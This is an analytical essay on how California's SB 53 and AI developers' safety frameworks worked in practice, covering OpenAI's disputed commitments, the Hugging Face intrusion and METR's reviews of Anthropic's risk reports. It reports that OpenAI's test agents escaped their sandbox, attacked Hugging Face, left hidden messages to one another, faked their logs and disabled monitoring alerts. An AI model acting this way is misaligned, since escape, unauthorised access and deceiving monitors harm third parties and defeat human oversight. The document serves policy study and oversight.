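OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangerous abilities. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI then requires safeguards against people misusing the model. If OpenAI uses the model widely in-house, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model might deceive its developers or sabotage their work.

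OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to get the rating. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, describes safeguards against malicious users at length, but OpenAI had less to report about safeguards against the model itself. The company had been monitoring in-house use for five months, but the system reviewed activity only after it had happened. OpenAI admitted that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report, the internal document in which it justifies its precautions.

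The gap had some practical importance because Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found the model better at sabotage than any it had evaluated before, although the model rarely acted deceptively.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued OpenAI had broken a legally binding promise. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had already explained why in the system card, in a note calling the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

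The disputed phrase does appear in the framework, but in a different column from the safeguards. This is the relevant row, in simplified form:

| What the model can do | Why that is dangerous | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| Automate serious cyberattacks | Attackers could do much more damage. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls might also undermine its other protections | Safeguards against misuse, for external release; safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal use |

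OpenAI's interpretation has some basis. If the safeguards exist to prevent a danger that arises only when a model is autonomous, a less autonomous model may not need them. OpenAI also called the items in the last column "guidelines". But it limited the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal use without adding a condition about autonomy, so its drafters evidently could have included one if they had wanted to.

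Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The plain text of the documents supports their reading.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, outsiders could not tell whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. OpenAI had no robust test for this and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The published evidence was mixed. The model passed 80% of OpenAI's simulated attack scenarios, up from 53% for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI took its performance as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it keep making progress after tens of hours of work.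 But it solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out that the model was dangerously good at hacking, so it assumed the model might be. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it assumed the model fell short. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the extra safeguards on either reading.

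### Why ambiguity favours the company

OpenAI was free to amend its framework and could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words about autonomy before the launch, although readers could then have seen it narrowing a safety commitment. Instead, it explained in the system card what it had meant by the original wording. It promised to make the framework clearer, but Zhu had found no newer version by July 2026.

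A developer that interprets its own promises can wait to see which reading a new model would satisfy. It also employs the people who drafted them, so it can say what they intended. The model is on sale during the dispute, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release. The state would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct, and a judge might hesitate to punish a company for breaking an ambiguous promise. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not broken commitments, so an honest misreading would not automatically excuse OpenAI, though it might reduce the fine.

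Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Legislators could apply the same rule to safety frameworks, so a developer that wanted to make a narrow promise would have to state its limits clearly. Lawyers would probably respond by adding more qualifications, and OpenAI's next framework already contained many.

### Risk tiers missing for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published that document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI designates it as its framework under SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. The newer framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each risk except manipulation.

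Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on September 14 that OpenAI had not assigned tiers to its three most recent major models: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations.

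The missing tiers matter less for hacking than for loss of control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI defines Critical in almost the same words as the top cyber tier, so anyone with both documents can work out that Astra belongs in tier 3. But the framework has no overall rating for loss of control. OpenAI tracks whether a model can speed up AI research and lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further study, but together these cover only part of the problem.

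OpenAI published some evidence relevant to the loss-of-control tiers, but did not say which tier it thought the evidence supported. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses the model's alignment, including its awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged a trend that might affect how well it can monitor its models by reading their reasoning. This matters because OpenAI defines a tier 2 model partly by its ability to evade such monitoring, and puts a model in tier 3 if monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

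It is less clear that OpenAI had promised to publish the tiers. OpenAI wrote that it uses them "where appropriate and practicable", and called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It promised to publish "details" of its risk assessments when it launches a model, but did not mention tier numbers. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that a company that sets its own rules has to follow through on them, but OpenAI's wording gives it room to argue that it did.

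The complaint is stronger if it relies on other parts of the framework. OpenAI wrote, without any such qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable. It also wrote that it currently estimates how likely and how severe a loss of control would be. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, for each new model. If OpenAI made the estimate for Astra, it apparently should have published a summary, and if it made no estimate, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI might answer that its alignment results were the summary, and a court would have to decide whether they were enough.

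Public text took the Midas Project a long way with both complaints, but the company held the remaining evidence:

| Question | What outsiders could see | What they needed from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex need misalignment safeguards? | OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity | Records of how widely its staff used the model |
| Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Mixed results from substitute tests | Full results and the experts' reasoning |
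| Were its safeguards good enough? | OpenAI admitted that its monitoring fell short of the standard for a safeguards report | Any other safeguards it used in-house |
| Did OpenAI assign risk tiers to Astra? | It published none | Records of its decision to release the model |

### What the Attorney General has done

The Attorney General could subpoena the missing evidence. In February a representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nearly ten months later, the office has not announced any action under SB 53 on either complaint.

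The California Attorney General's Office has pursued OpenAI over a different matter. In August it announced an investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. Its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena served on September 29. Fortune had reported the Astra complaint two weeks earlier, but the office connected the subpoena with incidents involving OpenAI's models. The office sued in November, and the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law instead of SB 53.

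The office may be examining the watchdog's complaints in private, but no developer is publicly known to have paid a fine for interpreting a framework too leniently.

### What a broken promise costs

A fine might not change a company's behavior much anyway. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, and a company at the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 18 hours. Suppose a new model would raise the company's revenue by 10%. Each day of delay would cost it about $137,000, so a delay of about a week would cost as much as the maximum fine. If the company needed a month to build a missing safeguard, it would save money by releasing the model without the safeguard and paying the fine.

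The imbalance is even greater for the biggest developers. In 2026, Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at close to $20 billion a year. A 10% gain on that would be worth $1 million every four and a half hours.

The state could allege several violations at once. If a court counted a separate violation for each of the three models on each of the three risks that have tiers, it would find nine in the Astra complaint. The maximum penalty would then be $9 million, still less than 2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

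A lawsuit would expose a developer to bad publicity as well as fines, and would let the state question its staff under oath. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, was now asking for a tougher law. One expert told the magazine that a tougher law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### The people doing the reading

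Few people examined OpenAI's disclosures in these cases. Nolan covered both complaints for Fortune, the Astra one with Forlini. Calvin and Johnston commented on GPT-5.3-Codex in February. They commented again when Fortune (2026) looked into the Hugging Face intrusion in July, saying that the model involved appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Encode had a staff of three in late 2025. A handful of people can keep up with a dozen frameworks, but whether a complaint gets filed may depend on whether one of them has a free week.

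Money is another weakness. Unlike a short seller, a nonprofit that exposes a false statement earns nothing from it, so it still has to find donors, and it may also need lawyers. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin, Johnston and the Midas Project. OpenAI linked the subpoenas to its court battle with Elon Musk, while Calvin accused the company of intimidation. The Midas Project made both of its SB 53 complaints afterwards, but answering a subpoena is a much heavier burden for a tiny nonprofit than for OpenAI.

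Watchdogs can ask companies for information, but companies choose how much to reveal. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google has committed in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson said that Google had carried out additional safety evaluations.

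A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects Deep Think had been running on this model all along. The Midas Project learned a fact by asking that Google had not volunteered, but an outsider could not confirm which model people had been using.

These intermediaries are not neutral either. The Midas Project argues that companies should not write their own safety standards, so evidence that companies break those standards helps its case. The Future of Life Institute is a campaign group with a similar interest in the grades it gives, and Stelling and colleagues had a link to one of the companies they scored. Bias matters more on questions such as whether a model is autonomous, where outsiders have to weigh incomplete evidence, than on claims anyone can check, such as the missing risk tiers.

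Journalists can correct for some of this. After publishing its story on GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the charge.

That correction is clearer than any the watchdogs have won from OpenAI. The company had called its wording ambiguous before the Midas Project complained, then left it unchanged for months. It clarified the alignment section of Astra's system card on September 9, but that was five days before Fortune reported the complaint.

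The Midas Project has had no more success with xAI. In August 2025, a week after first adopting its 50% limit on dishonesty, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the same test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. The Midas Project publicised the case, but xAI eventually dropped the limit. Fear of exposure may have prevented other breaches that nobody outside the companies would know about.

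### Employees as informed readers

OpenAI's staff know much of what the Midas Project could not find out, such as how widely the company used GPT-5.3-Codex in-house and whether anyone assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier. In Fortune's account, neither complaint relied on an inside source.

SB 53's special whistleblower protections would help only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. They would probably cover someone who tests models for dangerous autonomy, but not a programmer who noticed that hundreds of colleagues were using GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet this is the kind of fact needed to show that internal use was large-scale. This gives some support to the criticism, reported by Winshell, that late amendments left too few people eligible.

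The programmer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a suspected breach of the framework to the Attorney General. Outside testers have less protection under SB 53 because legislators dropped contractors from the bill. These testers include Apollo Research and Irregular, which both examined a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Ambiguous wording is less of an obstacle for a whistleblower than for a prosecutor. An employee only has to reasonably believe that the company broke the law, and several informed outsiders read OpenAI's promise in the stricter way. But a manager could point to the company's published interpretation and dismiss the concern.

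Employees who speak publicly take a larger risk. When OpenAI's subpoenas became known in 2025, Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote online that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. SB 53 would not protect such a post because it does not cover criticism made to the public.

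## The Hugging Face intrusion and the incident-reporting laws

The Midas Project could read the documents it complained about, but outsiders learn about a failure inside a developer's test systems only if the developer or a victim discloses it. SB 53 requires incident reports so that at least the state learns about the worst cases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the agency that receives those reports later said the law had not required one for this incident.

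### July 2026

That summer OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They ran as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction.

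The agents got out. About 700 of them attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. They were apparently looking for material that would help them pass the test. The public learned of this in stages:

- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems.
- **July 20:** OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which another unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.
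- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

Hugging Face found that the intruders had opened five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four kinds of event. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition.

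| What the developer must report | Did it happen here? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No. There were no injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No. The damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no injuries |
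| A frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary first published by Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that a developer has to report under the first three headings only after someone has suffered actual harm. By then the government would probably know about the disaster anyway. The remaining heading, deception, applies only when all of its conditions are met at once.

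In July Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information, but they might have tried every available method without hiding any of it. Later evidence makes deception look much more likely. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR's investigation found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, and faking a log is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors it.

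SB 53's exception for tests applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it took the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, and nothing suggests that it was trying to find out whether the agents would fake their logs.

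Arnold and Llerena think "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be the hardest condition to prove. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in ability, and this attack was far from causing mass injury. Their reading is reasonable but may concede too much, because SB 53's own definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control, and the agents did both. Nobody can say how much more likely a disaster now is, or whether to measure the increase against the developer's previous model, what experts believed the day before the attack, or something else.

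A developer therefore has to settle difficult questions about deception and future risk before it has any duty to report. Arnold and Llerena think this is backwards, because the state needs reports partly to answer those questions.

### The answer from Cal OES

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, deputy director for the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

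Snow spoke before METR published its findings. The faked logs might have changed the answer on deception, though Cal OES could still have decided that the attack did not show enough catastrophic risk. A spokesperson later defended the law's scope in general terms, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The 15-day deadline makes it harder to correct a first judgement. By July 21 at the latest, OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so any report was due by August 5, about three weeks before the outside investigators published theirs. OpenAI could examine its logs during that time, but Cal OES could not demand them under SB 53.

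The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which favours developers that monitor their systems less closely. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If Hugging Face had also missed the intrusion, the 15 days might not have started.

### How the facts came out

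Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that no comparable rule requires an AI developer to tell the public that its models did the hacking.

OpenAI published a first account in July and a longer report on August 26. It also told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. In the August report, it said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding more monitoring. These changes, if OpenAI made them, are the kind that a disclosure law should produce. But they followed an attack that the victim had already made public, not a report that the law required.

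OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigate. They produced much of the best evidence about how the agents behaved, including the faked logs, which nobody could have found by comparing published documents. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine:

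- how well its safeguards had worked;
- how far its security had failed;
- how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

The investigators stated these limits openly, so a careful reader would not mistake their silence about OpenAI's management for approval. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought they had done a good job but said their report barely touched on the company's organisational failures. A company that invites investigators in can decide which of its failures they study, and in this case the investigation excluded the subjects a regulator would probably have started with.

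Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident, in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Meta and Anthropic each disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records but got little.

Outside experts quickly identified what was missing. Arnold and Llerena cite questions from Stephen Casper about how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, how their safeguards differed from those on released models, and how much effort it took to stop them. The answers would help show whether this was a careless test of a moderately capable model or a well-run test of an alarming one. Academics, bloggers, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly asked such questions. Supporters of disclosure hope for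 this kind of expert scrutiny, but the experts could not make OpenAI answer.

### What the state receives in confidence

Even if the attack had qualified as a reportable incident, a report to Cal OES might have contained less than OpenAI published voluntarily, because these reports need to include only a few basic facts. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

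Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, but Cal OES has to review only those from developers and could have ignored it.

Large developers' summaries of internal risk, normally sent every three months, might be more useful in a case like this, because the public had no access to one of the models involved. On that schedule, OpenAI's second summary would have been due around the end of June, after the company had noticed irregular activity. Only OpenAI and the state can check whether the summary mentioned that activity. It may not have needed to, because the law requires summaries of risk assessments, not lists of things that went wrong. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess less when its reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment.

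The statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces sets different rules for who may see each kind of document:

| Document | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Incident report | Cal OES, and the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on |
| Whistleblower report | The officials who receive it, and the same outside bodies if Cal OES or the Attorney General passes it on |
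| Summary of risk from internal use | Personnel with a specific need to know; the clause that lets the state pass on the other two does not mention it |

Before sharing an incident or whistleblower report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Whistleblower reports, like the other two kinds of document, are exempt from the public records law.

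It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES could show a worrying summary to a federal laboratory whose staff could understand it. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because information about unreleased models may be what the federal government most needs for national security. The restriction protects companies' secrets, and developers might write less candidly if they expected their summaries to circulate widely. But Cal OES would have only two SB 53 posts under the proposed budget, so it needs outside help more than most agencies do.

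Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor anonymised annual reports starting in January 2027. If nobody reported the Hugging Face attack, the first report may not include it. A report with no incidents would still give legislators some evidence of how little the definition covers.

Confidentiality also hides whether developers report cases that fit the law better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deception outside a test, OpenAI could not rely on the exception for evaluations, but the state would still have to show increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

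### The Attorney General's lawsuit

On November 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two laws that are much older and broader than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong post, the state argues that the agents interfered with other people's use of their property and that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangers anyone in California with an internet-connected device.

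Part of the case is based on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight. Bonta alleges that these were misleading, because in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), one of these was the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring.

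OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. Some of the others may have been trivial, and the public cannot judge how many were. Officials could find this gap without understanding machine learning, as long as they had the legal power to ask for the total.

The state says it got little else. In the complaint, it accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated this charge when announcing the suit. If the charge is true, it also weakens the idea that the Attorney General's general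 powers can make up for the inspection powers that SB 53 lacks. A court can order a company to comply with a subpoena, but that takes time.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals, and that it would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office. The reply, as Boone quotes it, does not explain the gap between 80 and 27. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

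The complaint does not appear to rely on SB 53, which is in neither the caption nor Vinyas's list of the claims. The state could still invoke SB 53 indirectly through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers practices that other laws make unlawful. But according to Vinyas's summary, the unlawful conduct alleged under that law is the nuisance.

There are several plausible reasons for leaving SB 53 out. Cal OES had already said that the attack was not reportable, which would have made it awkward for another part of the state government to sue over a missing report. Since May, OpenAI has treated the Frontier Governance Framework, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53, so a breach of the Preparedness Framework might not count as a broken commitment under that law. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith.

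The remedies differ too. Under SB 53, the state can seek fines. In this case it also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money and give up profits. The fines could be small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every person OpenAI had misled.

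The older laws have let California act without waiting for a better AI statute, but they are a slow way to learn about accidents. A commenter on Vinyas's post doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues.

### Proposals to widen the duty to report

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report loss of control and the theft of a model even if nobody has been harmed. Developers would also have to report unexpected events that reveal either advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or failures of safety and security. They argue that the threshold for reporting should be low because the report can be short. Legislators could save high thresholds for more burdensome disclosures.

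Mission Local reports that OpenAI has also publicly called for a stronger SB 53. This is welcome from a company whose leaders opposed SB 1047, but a general request for a tougher law is easy to make. If the Attorney General is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI resisted disclosure in the autumn after calling for more of it in August.

Cal OES reasonably argues that California should not collect reports of every cyber incident at an AI company. The state would learn nothing about dangerous models from a report that an employee fell for a fake email. But Arnold and Llerena do not propose anything so broad, and legislators could write a fairly simple requirement. Developers could be required to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system or leaves its test environment without permission. Neither rule would require anyone to decide whether the model was deceptive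 or how much the incident had raised the risk of catastrophe.

The number of reports would be manageable. If eight large developers each lost control of their agents 80 times a year, Cal OES would receive 640 reports, or about 12 a week. The employee who screened car complaints at NHTSA handled about 330 a day, though an AI report would take longer to understand. But the misread reports about General Motors show that collecting information helps little if nobody follows it up.

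A harder problem is that wider reporting can hurt companies that report honestly. OpenAI's count of its failures became evidence in a lawsuit against it, and other companies may respond by counting less carefully. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers anonymise and combine some reports. That would make developers more willing to share, but it would also stop outsiders from seeing when one company had far more escapes than another. For serious events, a clear duty to report, with a real penalty for failing to do so, is probably better than anonymity.

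Timing is easier to fix. During an emergency, a developer could send a one-line notice, then a full report once it had contained the problem or when officials asked for one. Arnold and Llerena would reserve urgent deadlines for the small number of incidents that need a rapid response from the police or others.

They also want officials to be able to write detailed rules and investigate. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the incident-reporting section lets Cal OES make regulations for only one purpose, which is to allow developers to comply with an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead. Only the Legislature could add a fifth kind of incident or lengthen the form. In November, the governor's office recommended that developers report more kinds of incident.

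Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Calvin says SB 1047 would have let the state begin work on mandatory audits and would have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Both supported the bill, and nobody can test what it would have achieved. An auditor might have found the weak sandbox before the agents did, or might have checked only whether OpenAI had a written policy on sandboxes.

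### What more expertise could have done

Most of the problems with incident reporting came from how the laws were written. Even a leading AI expert at Cal OES would have had to conclude that the attack injured nobody, and would have worked from the short description required by the form. Legislators chose those limits and could change them without resolving any scientific question.

Expertise mattered more for the clause on deception. Before the August hearing, a specialist might have asked OpenAI whether the agents had tampered with their logs, and might have made a stronger case that this kind of escape increases catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could have declined to answer. METR and Redwood Research had the technical knowledge but saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

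Expertise also does not guarantee that a company will notice its own accidents. OpenAI employs far more specialists than any state agency could hire, but says it learned of this accident from the victim.

The state's lack of expertise may become a bigger problem if it wins its lawsuit. Bonta only had to compare figures to show that OpenAI had disclosed a fraction of its incidents. But to order the company to fix its testing, a judge would need to know how secure a sandbox must be to contain a model that can find flaws the sandbox's makers missed. Someone would then have to check that OpenAI had built such a sandbox.

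## Expert review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the EU's technical regulator

Anthropic has let outsiders check some of its safety claims, although California does not require this. Several times in 2026, METR read Anthropic's reports on catastrophic risk, usually along with unpublished internal material, and published its opinion. METR's staff test advanced models professionally, so their reviews give some idea of what a disclosure law could gain from readers with both expertise and access.

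In its reviews of Anthropic's February reports, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this. In November it suggested that Anthropic's August report could have given readers a clearer idea of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### A survey of 16 employees

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered automated research, in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers. The worry is that models might improve faster than anyone could learn to control them. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

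Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey. Its most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, so even if all 16 had answered "unlikely", the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low.

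Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one participant had never directly answered the question. METR wrote one review of the text as it stood and another of the corrected text it expected Anthropic to publish.

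In a summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the public had used the model for months with no credible evidence that it had automated a dangerous field of science.

METR had reached a similar verdict in March on a separate Anthropic report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and makes two major objections to the evidence. Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behaviour if the model detected that it was being tested, and the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was again a small staff survey.

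Anthropic privately told METR about problems that the public report left out. An automated scan that checked whether training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. A test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks also had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. These disclosures made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more suspicious that other experiments contained undetected errors.

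Opus 4.6 was on sale throughout both reviews, so METR could not have influenced its release. METR also counted the absence of major incidents as evidence that the model was safe, which a reviewer could not do before a model's release.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also reported signs that AI was speeding up the company's research.

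METR was able to compare the public report with a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the differences:

| Source | How much faster? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private version, August | The best estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2 |
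| METR's calculation from the private version | One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 |
| METR's own assessment, October | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear goals |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also suggested that describing the speedup in Anthropic's progress as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make a year's progress in six months.

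The problem with Anthropic's public statement is that it said the factor was below 2 without mentioning that it might be above 2. The statement matched Anthropic's best estimate and may even have been literally true in October. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and 80% of a doubling is an increase of 80%, or a factor of 1.8. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that such a statement was false, and SB 53's good-faith exception would probably protect it anyway.

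METR's estimate is very uncertain. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not all agree on the answer, and METR wrote that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR saw test results for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got access to the models themselves.

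The public can check even less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what had been redacted.

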